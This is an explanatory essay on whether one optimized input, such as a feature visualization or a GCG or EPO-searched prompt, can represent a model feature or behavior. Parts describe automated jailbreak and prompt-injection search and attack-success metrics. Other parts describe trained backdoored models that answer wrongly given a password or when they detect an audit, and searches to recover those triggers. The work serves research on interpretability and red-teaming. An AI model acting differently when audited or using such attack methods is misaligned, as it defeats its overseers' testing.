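# Whether a single optimized exemplar can stand for a model behavior or feature

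## What an optimized exemplar is and what it is used to claim

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Its smallest working part is the neuron (often called a "unit" in research on image models), which combines numbers from earlier neurons into a single number, its activation. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what each neuron responds to, by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until the network's outputs are good. This process doesn't produce a description of what each neuron does, or a full account of how the whole network behaves. A company can train a chatbot to refuse requests for weapon designs and still not know which wordings get around the refusal.

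One way to find out what triggers a feature or behavior is to search for an input that triggers it strongly and examine that input. Neuroscientists used this approach first. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat a series of images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the computer methods, opens with this experiment. An exemplar is an input offered as an illustration of what triggers a feature or behavior. An optimized exemplar is one that a search built by raising a score, rather than one that a researcher picked from existing data.

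Authors often show one such exemplar as if it described the whole feature or behavior. This is sometimes fair, depending on what claim the exemplar has to support and on a few assumptions about the search that people rarely check.

### One objective behind all the searches

A feature is a property of the input that some part of a model responds to. The part may be a single neuron, but single neurons are awkward to study because many respond to several unrelated things. Models also seem to have far more features than neurons, as *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains. Researchers on language models therefore often study latents. The activity at one point inside a model is a long list of numbers, and a latent is one learned direction in that list, roughly a weighted mixture of neurons. Researchers usually find latents with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained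 to rebuild the list through a much wider middle layer, while a penalty keeps most of that layer at zero for any given input. Each slot in the middle layer is a latent and ideally corresponds to a single concept, which is why *ContextBench* (2025) recommends latents over neurons as targets.

The most straightforward way to label a latent is dataset search. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers run a large body of text through the model, keep the few passages that activate the latent most, and summarize what those passages share.

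Feature visualization, also known as activation maximization, builds the input instead. For an image model the procedure starts from random noise. The computer works out the gradient, which gives for every pixel how fast the activation would rise if that pixel changed a little, and then moves all the pixels a small step in the rising direction:

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂a/∂x(t)

Here a is the activation, x(t) is the image after t steps and ε is the step size. The network itself stays frozen; only the image changes. Left to itself this tends to go wrong. Nguyen and colleagues reproduce an image that an image classifier labels "bell pepper" with high activation and that no person would recognize as anything at all. So nearly everyone subtracts a penalty for inputs of an unwanted sort, and the search takes this form:

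x* = argmax over x of [score(x) − penalty(x)]

"Argmax over x" means the x that maximizes the bracketed expression. In *SALVE* (2025), which visualizes sparse-autoencoder latents in an image model, the score is the latent's activation. The penalty has two parts, one for extreme pixel values and one for abrupt changes between neighboring pixels.

Text needs a different search from images because words can't be adjusted gradually the way pixel brightness can. The program swaps tokens (words or word fragments) in and out of a prompt and keeps the swaps that improve the objective, which is nearly the same as for images. Cardoso and colleagues write it as the latent's activation minus a weight λ times the average surprisal of each next token under the language model, which penalizes improbable text such as gibberish more than fluent text. When they added this penalty to a standard token-swapping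 search, heavier weights led to weaker activations across the whole set of latents.

Red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave, applies the same structure to safety testing with a different score. Human experts did most of it at first, but programs now do much of it. *Red-Bandit* (2025) defines the automated version as finding the prompt p that maximizes r(T(p)), where T is the target model and r grades the harmfulness of its reply. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained one language model to write questions for another. They scored the questions by the expected offensiveness of the reply, and added a penalty that grew as the question-writer drifted from its starting distribution, which kept it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring question.

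A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safety training taught it to refuse. A search for jailbreaks can use a plain probability as its score. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) fix a target response y and look for the prompt x that maximizes p(y | x), the model's probability of giving exactly that response, then add terms that favor fluent and varied prompts. Penalties can also be hard limits. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's trained attacker of the same name, which works mainly on prompt injections, instructions hidden in, say, a web page that an AI agent reads. The attacker receives a reward for a working attack, but zero if the attack touches something a real adversary could not have controlled.

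Results of such searches usually appear as an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that this sounds like the share of attacks that succeed, but published figures mostly give the share of goals (such as "get instructions for a phishing site") that attackers achieved. That share depends heavily on how many tries each goal gets. A prompt that works one time in a hundred has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of working at least once in 392 tries. Wallace and colleagues count an evaluation case as a success if at least one attack on it works, which is a common but generous convention.

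### Five things an exemplar may have to prove

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the article that made these pictures widely known, gives the clearest example. It examines unit 143 in mixed4a, a middle layer of GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories. A plain search for an image that activates this unit produced a picture with eyes and downward-curving edges. Anyone who saw only that picture would conclude that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. A second search added a term that pushed several images to differ from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had edges curving upward, but they all had the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset that activated the unit broadly fit this pattern, though one showed a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur.

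Somebody holding the first picture might want to say any of the following about unit 143:

- **Existence.** Some image activates it strongly.
- **Worst case.** No image activates it much more strongly than this one.
- **Description.** It detects dog fur.
- **Rate.** It fires strongly on 2% of the photographs people upload. (The figure is invented.)
- **Absence.** No picture without a dog in it activates the unit strongly.

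The picture proves only the existence claim, which anyone can check by feeding the picture to the network and reading the activation. The description "the top of a dog's head" was too narrow, and it took more pictures to show that. The spoon refutes the absence claim, and studying the optimized image would not have led anyone to the spoon. The picture can't support the rate claim either, because a program assembled it from noise, so it carries no information about how often people photograph dogs.

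All five also apply to safety testing, which is where the term "worst case" comes from. A tester who finds one working jailbreak has shown that the model can produce the forbidden answer. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof" but criticize the numbers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses odds to express the asymmetry between showing that a behavior exists and showing that it is absent. If a testing procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, one reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behavior by 1/ε, or by 20 if ε is 0.05. A clean run leaves those odds roughly unchanged when the failure is rare, however many prompts the testers used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that a red team that identifies no risks has not shown that the risks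 are low.

Rates can also mislead, though less obviously, because they depend on how the model is questioned. Perez and colleagues asked their chatbot half a million questions written by a language model with no special training, and 3.7% of the replies were offensive. After they trained the question-writer to provoke offensive replies, the same chatbot's rate passed 40%. Both numbers are correct, but each describes the chatbot under a particular way of questioning it, and neither is its general rate of offensive replies. Kaur generalizes the point to harm rates, which depend on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as on the model, so a tester who changes any of these gets a different number from the same model.

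Interpretability researchers most often want to claim that an optimized exemplar describes what a part of a model detects. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) collects statements from the literature about what feature visualizations are for, in which the verb "detect" recurs. A 2018 article in that collection promises to answer "what does each single neuron detect?"

### Why build an input when a dataset is at hand?

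Olah and colleagues argue that optimization is useful because it separates what causes a response from "things that merely correlate with the causes". Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit activated by a photograph of a bird on a branch. The unit could be responding to the bird or the branch, and if birds in the dataset usually sit on branches, more photographs may not settle which. Nothing pushes a search that starts from noise toward a branch unless the branch raises the score.

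Dataset search also has the problem that the dataset may lack informative inputs, and its peculiarities affect the results. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. In one dataset, the top sentences strongly suggested song titles. In sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones also seemed to share a clear pattern, but it had nothing to do with song titles. Cardoso and colleagues add that running a model over a huge corpus makes sense for labeling thousands of latents at once, but much less sense for studying a single direction. Their own search takes around 80 seconds per latent on one graphics processor.

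The causal argument is sound as a statement about the search, but it doesn't establish that people learn more from the pictures. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this directly. Participants saw nine reference images for a unit, then two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different spot. They had to pick the copy that activated the unit more, which someone who understands what causes the response should do well. The optimized images helped a little, but no more than ordinary photographs did. People were right 68% of the time with optimized references, 66 to 67% with dataset photographs and other alternatives, and 60% with no references, where guessing gives 50%.

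Natural photographs helped people more than optimized images did on an easier task. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two photographs would activate a unit strongly. Accuracy was 92% after seeing natural examples and 82% after seeing optimized ones. With a single reference image, which is how many papers present a unit, accuracy fell to 73% and 65%.

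The penalty may be part of the explanation. Olah and colleagues place penalties on a spectrum from none to strong. Without a penalty, the search returns noise. A strong penalty, such as requiring the image to look like a real photograph, produces realistic results but can bring back misleading correlations, because an image generator trained on photographs has also learned that birds sit on branches. The search therefore best separates what causes the model's response from what merely appears alongside it when the penalty is weakest, which is also when the images are hardest to read.

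For text, the evidence is somewhat more favorable to optimization. Cardoso and colleagues had three raters judge prompts for 60 latents. The prompts that activated a latent more than any dataset passage did were nearly all interpretable, even without a fluency penalty. But the raters could see an explanation of the latent and its top dataset passages, so they were judging whether a known pattern was visible in the prompt, which is a lot easier than discovering the pattern from the prompt alone.

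### The inference in four premises

To get from "the search returned this input" to "this is what the feature or behavior is", one has to assume roughly the following.

1. **The search reaches the best input, or one as good.** A search that improves its input by small changes can stop at a local optimum, an input that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere.
2. **Equally good inputs look alike.** Li and colleagues give a case where they do not. To make a model say "over the lazy dog", one can ask it to repeat the phrase, or one can write "The quick brown fox jumps" and let it continue. Both prompts work very well, and a search that only maximizes will reveal one of them.
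3. **The response at the top tells us about the response lower down.** Borowski and colleagues raise the worry that extreme images leave out features which produce, say, 70% of the maximum activation.
4. **The exemplar resembles the inputs the claim is about.** Those are usually photographs people take or messages people send, and a string of gibberish tokens is a poor stand-in for a message.

The five claims differ widely in how much they depend on these premises. An existence claim needs none of them, so it holds despite almost any criticism of the search. A worst-case claim needs only the first. But because the search maximizes the score minus the penalty, the highest score among all inputs may be far higher than the exemplar's, so "worst" only means worst among inputs that the penalty allows. That restriction may be acceptable when the penalty matches a real limit on attackers, as GPT-Red's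 validity rule is meant to. It is harder to defend when someone chose the penalty because it produced nicer pictures.

A descriptive claim needs all four premises. A claim that a behavior is absent depends most on a strong version of the first, that the search would have found an offending input if one existed. Even if all four hold, they don't establish how often the behavior occurs. Someone who knows exactly what triggers it still has to count how often the trigger appears in use.

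Leavitt and Morcos (2020) had similarly argued, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, that pictures of what activates a single neuron encourage three assumptions that may mislead: that the picture is typical of the neuron's behavior, that the neuron has its own well-defined job in the network, and that what holds for the neuron holds for the whole network. The four premises above together make up the first assumption. They don't cover the other two, which concern the step from the neuron to the network and could be wrong even if the description of the neuron were perfect. Leavitt and Morcos cite the "sentiment neuron", a unit in a text model whose activation tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When other researchers switched it off, the model's ability to detect sentiment barely declined.

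They also retell an example from Ferenc Huszár which shows that a flawless search is not enough. Imagine a neuron that responds to Gaussian noise, the static produced by drawing each pixel value independently from a bell curve centered on mid-gray. If the neuron activates more strongly for images that are more probable under this distribution, its best possible input is a plain gray square, because gray is the most probable value for each pixel. Yet random draws almost never produce a gray square. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and typical static lies about the square root of that number, or 388 standard deviations, from uniform gray. The first two premises hold, because the search has found the true maximum and there is no other. The fourth fails completely, because a reader shown the gray square would not guess that the neuron responds to static.

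Leavitt and Morcos also argue that showing that some optimal input exists, or that it has a certain look, tests only a weak hypothesis. They ask for falsifiable predictions, for example that changing one part of the network's internal activity will change a specified part of its output. They want researchers who show an individual example to report where it falls in the distribution of whatever they are measuring.

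## Starting points and local optima

Whether a search reaches the best input depends on how the score varies across inputs. Suppose the input is a single number x between 0 and 1, and the score is a feature's response. The response rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 0.8 at x = 0.45, then falls to 0 at x = 0.9. It rises again to 1.0 at x = 0.95 and falls to 0 at x = 1. Both peaks are local optima, because a small step in either direction lowers the response. The basin of attraction of a local optimum is the set of starting points from which a search ends there. A search that always moves uphill ends at the broad peak if it starts below 0.9 and at the narrow peak if it starts above 0.9, so the two basins cover 90% and 10% of the starting points.

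A researcher who runs this search once, from a random start, will usually report the broad peak and miss an input with a 25% stronger response. A colleague who uses ten random starts and keeps the best result has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of landing in the narrow basin at least once. When she does, she reports only the narrow peak, even though her other starts almost certainly found the broad one. Her result is correct for a worst-case claim but misleading as a description of the feature, because about 34% of all inputs draw a response above 0.5 by lying near the broad peak, and only 5% by lying near the narrow one.

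*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced activation maximization and listed three options for handling multiple local optima: average the results, keep the one with the highest activation, or display them all. Averaging the two peaks above gives x = 0.70, where the response is only 0.36. A reader would learn that there are two peaks only if both were displayed.

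### Four ways to miss a peak

Trying more starting points helps when a search misses a peak because of where it began, but a search can also miss one because of chance differences along the way. An image has thousands of pixels, so the search can climb in many directions, and tiny differences early on can decide which one it takes. The thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes six searches that produced similar but not identical images, even though they began from the same noise image with the same settings and a fixed random seed. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, saw the same thing and attribute it to the low-precision arithmetic of graphics processors, which doesn't give exactly the same result every time.

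Researchers who keep only the highest-scoring result can also discard other peaks they found. Bladon and Bent used TRIBE v2, a network that predicts how a person's brain will respond to a video, to search for images that would activate seven regions of the visual cortex, with five restarts per region. All five images for the fusiform face area, a region known for responding to faces, had facial features, but the clearest face did not have the highest predicted activation. Bladon and Bent therefore advise looking through all the restarts to choose a representative image. This introduces a different bias, since a person who already knows what the region does will tend to pick the picture that fits. In their own figure, they replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face their method had produced, and they mention the replacement in the caption.

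The last cause is the penalty or the parameterization, which is the set of numbers the program adjusts to change the input. A penalty changes the peaks. If the program subtracts 0.3 from the score of every x above 0.9, the narrow peak falls to 0.7, and even a perfect search will return the broad one. A parameterization leaves the position and height of every peak the same, but it can "stretch and shrink" the basins, as *Feature Visualization* explains. If a new parameterization expands the segment from 0.9 to 1 to half the line's length, random starts on the new line will reach the narrow peak half the time instead of a tenth of the time, although the feature has not changed.

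For images, the usual change of this kind is to adjust the strengths of the wave patterns that add up to the picture, instead of its pixels. This gives much better-looking results. Olah and his co-authors couldn't tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads to different optima. When they multiplied the number of steps in ordinary searches, the results kept improving, so those searches had not yet reached an optimum. Some of what people call local optima may just be the results of searches that stopped too early.

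Bladon and Bent ran the face search in grayscale and again in color, which triples the number of values to adjust. The predicted activations were almost identical (0.339 and 0.343), but the color image had a layer of fine pink and teal texture over the face. Comparing only the activations would miss this effect of the parameterization.

### Climbing through text one token at a time

When a program searches for a prompt by swapping tokens, a local optimum is a prompt that no single swap improves. The standard method of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for finding jailbreaks. It works equally well for a harmless goal, such as finding a ten-token prompt that activates a latent that responds to text about magnets as strongly as possible.

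1. Start from any ten tokens, run them through the model and read the latent's activation at the last token.
2. Estimate the effect of every possible swap. To do this, the program writes each token as a long row of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary. Multiplying that row by the model's table of token vectors gives the same result as looking the token up, but a multiplication has a gradient and a lookup does not. One backward pass through the model then gives, for each position and each token in the vocabulary, a rough estimate of how the activation would change if that token stood there.
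3. For each position, shortlist the k tokens with the best estimates.
4. Make a batch of candidate prompts. Each is a copy of the current prompt in which a randomly drawn token from the shortlist replaces the token at one random position.
5. Run all the candidates through the model, measure their real activations and keep the best.
6. Return to step 2 with the new prompt, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

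Cardoso and colleagues tested GCG on latents with a shortlist of 512 tokens and 50 rounds of 32 candidates, or 1,600 candidates for each starting prompt. *Talking Nonsense* (2024), which applies GCG to gibberish prompts, uses 1,000 rounds of 256 candidates, or 160 times as many candidates in total. The shorter runs take little enough compute to repeat for hundreds of latents, but they are more likely to end before the search reaches a local optimum.

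A GCG run depends heavily on which tokens the random draw in step 4 happens to include, because the estimates from step 2 are poor. Cardoso and colleagues took prompts from earlier GCG runs, generated new swaps from a shortlist of 1,024 tokens, and checked which ones raised the activation. Tokens near the bottom of the shortlist raised it almost as often as tokens near the top. The top tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, so the gradient does occasionally identify a very good swap. When they drew swaps from the language model's own predictions instead, they found many improvements that the gradient had ranked low.

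Some improvements require two changes at once, a problem that better estimates wouldn't solve. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) gives the example of an important word made of two tokens. Swapping in either token alone makes the text less fluent and may not increase the activation, so a search that penalizes clumsy text will reject both swaps and never reach the whole word.

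*ContextBench* includes an extreme case of an optimum that search rarely reaches. It trained small models to answer science questions wrongly whenever a secret password appeared in the prompt, then tried to recover the password by searching for prompts that made wrong answers likely. GCG found the one-token password, "flower", in 2.5% of attempts, and never found the longer passwords, "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower". Half a password has no effect on the model, so no slope leads to the full password, and the basin around it includes little more than the password itself.

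### The same start, three times over

Cardoso and colleagues also measured how much the starting prompt and the random draws affect the outcome. Their main collection has 486 latents from Gemma 2 2B, Google's small 26-layer language model. They took 81 latents from each of six layers and balanced the selection between latents that fire often and rarely, on many different tokens and on few, and at a single token and across a whole passage. They divided each result by the activation of the best dataset passage, so 1.0 means that the search did as well as the dataset.

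They tested starting points on 50 of these latents, all from the last three of the six layers, where GCG has the most trouble. To favor hard latents within those layers, they sorted the latents into five groups from easiest to hardest and drew 5, 8, 10, 12 and 15 from them, respectively. They measured difficulty by how far GCG's activations stayed below the best dataset passage's, averaged over the whole run and over six starting prompts. The results therefore describe GCG on difficult targets, and results for an average latent should be more reassuring.

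Each latent had six runs, three starting from a prompt written by a language model and three from a string of random tokens. Three runs from the same start typically ended far apart. The median gap between the highest and lowest was 0.20 of the latent's activation on the best dataset passage, or 10 units if that activation is 50. Because the three runs shared a start, the whole gap comes from random draws during the runs.

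The starting prompt also mattered, though less clearly. The model-written start gave the better result in 62% of configurations. But this compared only one model-written prompt with one random prompt, chosen because they were the best and worst of the six prompts in the main experiment, and some of the original difference between them was probably luck. If each of the 50 latents counts as one configuration, 62% is 31 of 50, and the model-written start would do at least that well about 6% of the time if the two starts were equally good. This is at most suggestive evidence that model-written starts are better in general, while the evidence that chance along the path matters is strong.

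Both results measure how high the search scored, not how many different patterns it found. If the two peaks in the opening example had the same height, repeated searches would return identical scores even if the inputs they found had nothing in common. Conversely, two runs may both show that a latent responds to magnets, yet their scores may differ by 0.20 because one run found a better context for the word.

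*XDream* varies the codes fed to an image generator to find images that activate visual neurons. Repeating each search from ten different sets of random codes changed the final activation by less than 10% (one standard deviation). The starting point therefore matters little to someone who only wants a strong stimulus, but the ten images may still show different things. *XDream* also blended pairs of optimized images from different starts and measured the response to the blends, which is a sensible way to look for separate peaks. If the activation drops between two high-scoring images, there is a valley on the direct path between them.

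### Populations that turn into one family

Improving many prompts at once might avoid these traps. Thompson and colleagues do this with evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), designed to find prompts that both activate a feature and read like ordinary text. EPO keeps eight prompts, each with its own fluency weight λ, from 0.1, where activation is nearly all that matters, to 10, where the text must be very natural. In every round, each prompt produces 32 children through GCG-style swaps. EPO pools the children and, for each of the eight weights, selects the one with the best combined score. GCG is the special case with one prompt and λ = 0.

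The same child may fill several slots. Thompson and colleagues got much worse results when they forbade this, but allowing it means that one successful prompt's descendants can fill the entire population within a few rounds. Every 30 rounds, EPO also performs a step called a restart, which picks a weight at random, keeps the best prompt for that weight and deletes the other seven. This helps the search escape some local optima, but the new population still descends from a single prompt, so it explores much less than a fresh start would.

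Cardoso and colleagues argue that EPO converges on minor variations of one prompt. Thompson and colleagues' published outputs are consistent with this. For one neuron in layer 17 of the language model Pythia-12B, a single run returned twelve prompts at different levels of fluency. Eight are versions of one sentence about something being a "hit on TV, streaming online", and three others are near-copies of one another. The run therefore covered much less of the input space than twelve distinct prompts would.

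Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times from different random prompts on one neuron in layer 10, and the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2. The neuron reacts to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Activations above 5 almost always come from such phrases, but many unrelated prompts produce lower activations. Someone who saw only the run that ended at 2.4 would have little reason to connect the neuron with examples. The 60 runs also turned up the Spanish "ejemplo", the misspelling "Exsample" and odd combinations such as "ie example". Thompson and colleagues note that the method has a mild tendency toward diversity because runs get stuck in different local optima. This helps only people who keep the results of all the runs.

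In Cardoso and colleagues' comparison, plain GCG reached a higher activation than EPO on 63.2% of latents. However, they ran GCG from six independent prompts and kept the best result, so in effect they compared six GCG starts with one EPO start. *ContextBench* reports the opposite ranking, with EPO ahead of GCG on 92.4% of latents, because it counts only outputs whose fluency is in the range of human writing, and most of GCG's are not. The two results are compatible, because which search comes closer to "the best input" depends on which inputs one accepts.

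*ContextBench* also partly addresses the problem of coordinated changes. Every 15 rounds, one of its EPO variants freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation and a random selection of others, then has a second language model rewrite the rest. This variant beat ordinary EPO on 60% of latents and lost on 37%, so allowing larger jumps helped somewhat.

Changing the score helped far more in another *ContextBench* experiment, which used a model trained to answer wrongly when a system log suggested that it was being audited. EPO could not find prompts with this trigger by making wrong answers more likely, because that score gave it almost no improvement to follow. *ContextBench* then used examples of the trigger to find a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks it, and searched for prompts that activated that direction. These prompts produced the wrong answers nearly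 every time. However, this method requires examples of the trigger, which is usually what an auditor is trying to discover.

### Keeping the searches apart

ADAPT, the method that Cardoso and colleagues propose, deals with starting points and crowding separately. In the first phase, it builds good starting prompts from single tokens by repeatedly adding words that are likely under the language model, sometimes in the middle of a prompt, and keeping the versions that activate the latent most. Three groups of prompts go through this process independently. In the second phase, ADAPT improves ten prompts over 25 rounds, using either gradient-guided swaps or swaps generated by the language model.

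The groups stay separate throughout. Each has two guaranteed places for its best prompts, so a strong prompt in one group can't push another group out. All groups compete for the other four places, but no group can take more than a set number of them. The penalty for unnatural text stays low at first so the search can explore freely, then rises.

ADAPT found a stronger prompt than GCG on 70.4% of the 486 latents, than EPO on 78.6%, and than BEAST on 84.0%. BEAST builds prompts from likely next words without using gradients. GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. GCG and BEAST tended to fail on different latents, which may be why combining them works well across the whole model.

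The remaining 29.6% of latents, about 144, are at least as informative about whether a search reaches the best input. On these, the older and simpler method found a stronger prompt than ADAPT did, so ADAPT's prompt was not the best one available. Nobody knows how often both methods missed an even stronger prompt, because comparing searches cannot show that either one reached the optimum.

Cardoso and colleagues also had people, including one author, rate each prompt from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). For GCG, prompts with stronger activation relative to the dataset were generally easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.645. ADAPT's prompts got significantly higher ratings than GCG's, and adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference. These ratings suggest that when a search for text that strongly activates a latent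 gets stuck at a low activation, it often returns text that people can't interpret. A better search is therefore useful even to someone who only wants a description of the latent.

However, each rater saw only one prompt per method. The ratings can show that a prompt illustrates a pattern the latent responds to, but not whether the latent also responds to a second pattern that the prompt leaves out. ADAPT's three groups could help, since they are meant to supply independent examples. But its final step returns only the prompt with the highest activation, and the benchmark scores only that one. A user who wants to know about several peaks has to look at the best prompt from each group.

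### When restarts agree

The earliest evidence on restarts, however, suggests that the starting point usually matters little. Erhan and colleagues searched for the preferred input of individual units, starting from nine random noise images per unit. Most of the nine searches arrived at roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This surprised them because a unit three layers deep can respond to its input in very complicated ways. They concluded that the response "appears to be unimodal", meaning that it has one peak, or at least that the search reliably finds the same one. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) summarize this as a general finding that different random starts usually lead to the same final image.

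Erhan and colleagues found that searches from different starting points converged on a single optimum, but they used small networks trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or on patches of natural photographs of 12 by 12. When they moved to patches of 20 by 20, the searches no longer converged. Size alone can't explain this, since the digits have nearly twice as many pixels as the larger patches. The researchers' explanation is that digits and tiny patches are simple kinds of image, and that a single pattern shouldn't be expected to sum up a unit trained on richer material. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows four runs for each of several channels in a deep layer of a network for ordinary photographs, and describes the results as heavily dependent on the initial image. *Feature Visualization* and most later work concern networks of that kind.

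Nguyen and colleagues explored the basins of such a network more directly by starting from photographs. They took two dissimilar training images from one category, such as a close-up of ostrich heads against the sky and a distant view of ostriches on grass, and blended them in varying proportions. Searches that started from the blends mostly produced one type of picture or the other and seldom a mixture, as one would expect if each type has its own basin.

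Different starting images sometimes led to the same kind of result. Searches for the "bell pepper" unit that started from a photograph of a stuffed or cut-open pepper ended with a whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that whole peppers might have a much larger basin because they are more common in the training data. They also consider that the network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers. The first explanation implies that the unit recognizes another kind of input that the whole-pepper image doesn't show, while the second implies that no such input is missing.

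For one unit deeper in the same network, searches started from a white photocopier and from a truck both ended at something like a yellow dog. This is better evidence for a dominant peak than agreement among searches started from noise, because a photocopier and a truck differ in many ways that the network can detect. Two images of random noise differ in every pixel, but they have the same average brightness and both lack large shapes and objects. If a unit also responds to fishermen seen from a distance, but the search reaches that peak only from an image resembling a lake and a sky, then practically none of the noise images fall in that peak's basin, and more noise restarts will not find it. Some researchers therefore start from clusters of dataset images. The same caution applies to random restarts in attacks on image classifiers.

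Even without a shared bias, agreement among a few restarts is evidence only against other peaks with large basins. Suppose nine independent starts all reach the same peak. If a second peak had a basin covering 30% of the starting points, all nine would miss it only 4% of the time (0.7^9), so their agreement is good evidence that no such peak exists. If the basin covered 10%, they would miss it 39% of the time. The number of restarts needed therefore depends on the size of the smallest basin that matters. Disagreement is easier to interpret, provided the searches have finished climbing and the differences are more than cosmetic. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) lists different random starts among the methods earlier researchers had used to find several facets of one neuron (distinct kinds of input to which it responds).

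Whether restarts agree also depends on how closely one compares them. In Bladon and Bent's images for the face region, the five restarts put eyes, noses and jaws in different places, but they all support the conclusion that the region responds to faces. The restarts agreed most closely for the parahippocampal place area, whose images Bladon and Bent found hardest to interpret. In real brains, this area responds to scenes and buildings. All five restarts produced straight parallel lines, but Bladon and Bent did not feel able to say that the images looked like scenes or architecture.

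## One feature that responds to several kinds of input

To test the second premise, that equally good inputs look alike, we first have to decide which differences between inputs matter. For example, five pictures can have the eyes and jaw in different places and still all show a face.

A facet is one of several distinct kinds of input that a feature responds to. In a network that sorts photographs into categories, the unit for "bell pepper" has to respond to both a single red pepper and a pile of green ones. These look different, but one short description covers both. But *Feature Visualization* shows that unit 55 in mixed4e, a middle layer of GoogLeNet, responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, and no ordinary concept covers all three. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Other inputs differ too little to change how anyone would describe the feature, such as the eight versions of one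 "hit on TV" sentence that a single EPO run returned.

How much a single exemplar misleads depends on how much the unit's exemplars differ. If they are near-copies of each other, one is enough. If the unit responds to red and green peppers, someone who sees only a red pepper may describe it a little too narrowly, but can easily guess that green peppers count too. If it responds to both cats and cars, someone who sees only a cat has no reason to think of cars.

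Nguyen and colleagues built an image for a unit in a late layer that looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated the unit most included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks. The unit may respond to one abstract concept, "something underwater", or to several concepts that the method failed to distinguish. Nguyen and colleagues tried two other techniques, which trace an activation back to the parts of the photograph responsible for it, but still couldn't tell which.

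### Ten starting points for one pepper

A search that starts from a photograph often ends at the same general type of picture. Nguyen and colleagues' method, multifaceted feature visualization, uses this tendency by starting one search from each type. They applied it to a version of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012:

1. Run all the training photographs of one category, about 1,300, through the network. For each one, record the activations of the 4,096 units in the next-to-last layer. This list is the photograph's code, and photographs that the network processes similarly have similar codes.
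2. Shorten each code to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the codes vary most. Then place the photographs on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep close neighbors close.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each photograph to the nearest of ten centers, moves each center to the middle of its photographs, and repeats.
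4. In each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest the center, pixel by pixel. The result is a blur with roughly the right colors in the right places.
5. Run an ordinary search for a strongly activating image, starting from this blur instead of from noise.

For the "grocery store" unit, the method produced rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a storefront seen from the parking lot. For "bell pepper", it produced a single red pepper on a white background, groups of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant and on a cutting board. For "bow tie", it produced ties on one person, on two people, and on cats.

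These results show the variety of images within a known category that can activate a unit. They were unlikely to reveal an unrelated concept, because the photographs in step 1 all came from the unit's own category. Even if the pepper unit also responded to red cars, no cluster of red cars would have formed. The method has a better chance of finding unrelated concepts in hidden units, which have no category. For each hidden unit, Nguyen and colleagues started from the 1,000 images or image patches that activated it most, drawn from a separate set of 50,000 photographs.

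Even when a concept is known, an image of just one of its facets can mislead. The network classified two of the grocery-store images as "custard apple" and "fig" with more confidence than as "grocery store", because many training photographs of grocery stores show little except rows of fruit. A person shown only one of these images would probably conclude that the unit detects fruit.

Nguyen and colleagues chose to use ten clusters, and k-means returns ten whether the photographs contain two distinct kinds or fifty. Too many clusters split one kind into near-copies, and too few merge distinct kinds. They call finding the true number of facets an open question. They also warn that a cluster may be the largest only because it is a leftover mix that k-means could not subdivide.

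The finished image also tends to keep the starting blur's color scheme, so a green pepper may be green partly because the search began with green. If ten different pictures each activate the unit strongly, they therefore show that it responds to ten appearances, but not that it responds to ten separate things.

Nguyen and colleagues noticed no facets in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the images for a single unit increasingly differed, first in rotation, pose and color, and later in the number and type of objects. This trend is plausible, but they did not measure it, and they picked the examples by hand to show variety.

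### A reward for being different

Clustering can only find facets that the photographs contain. In 2017, Olah and colleagues instead optimized several images at once, without photographs, and added a diversity term that raises the score when the images differ from one another.

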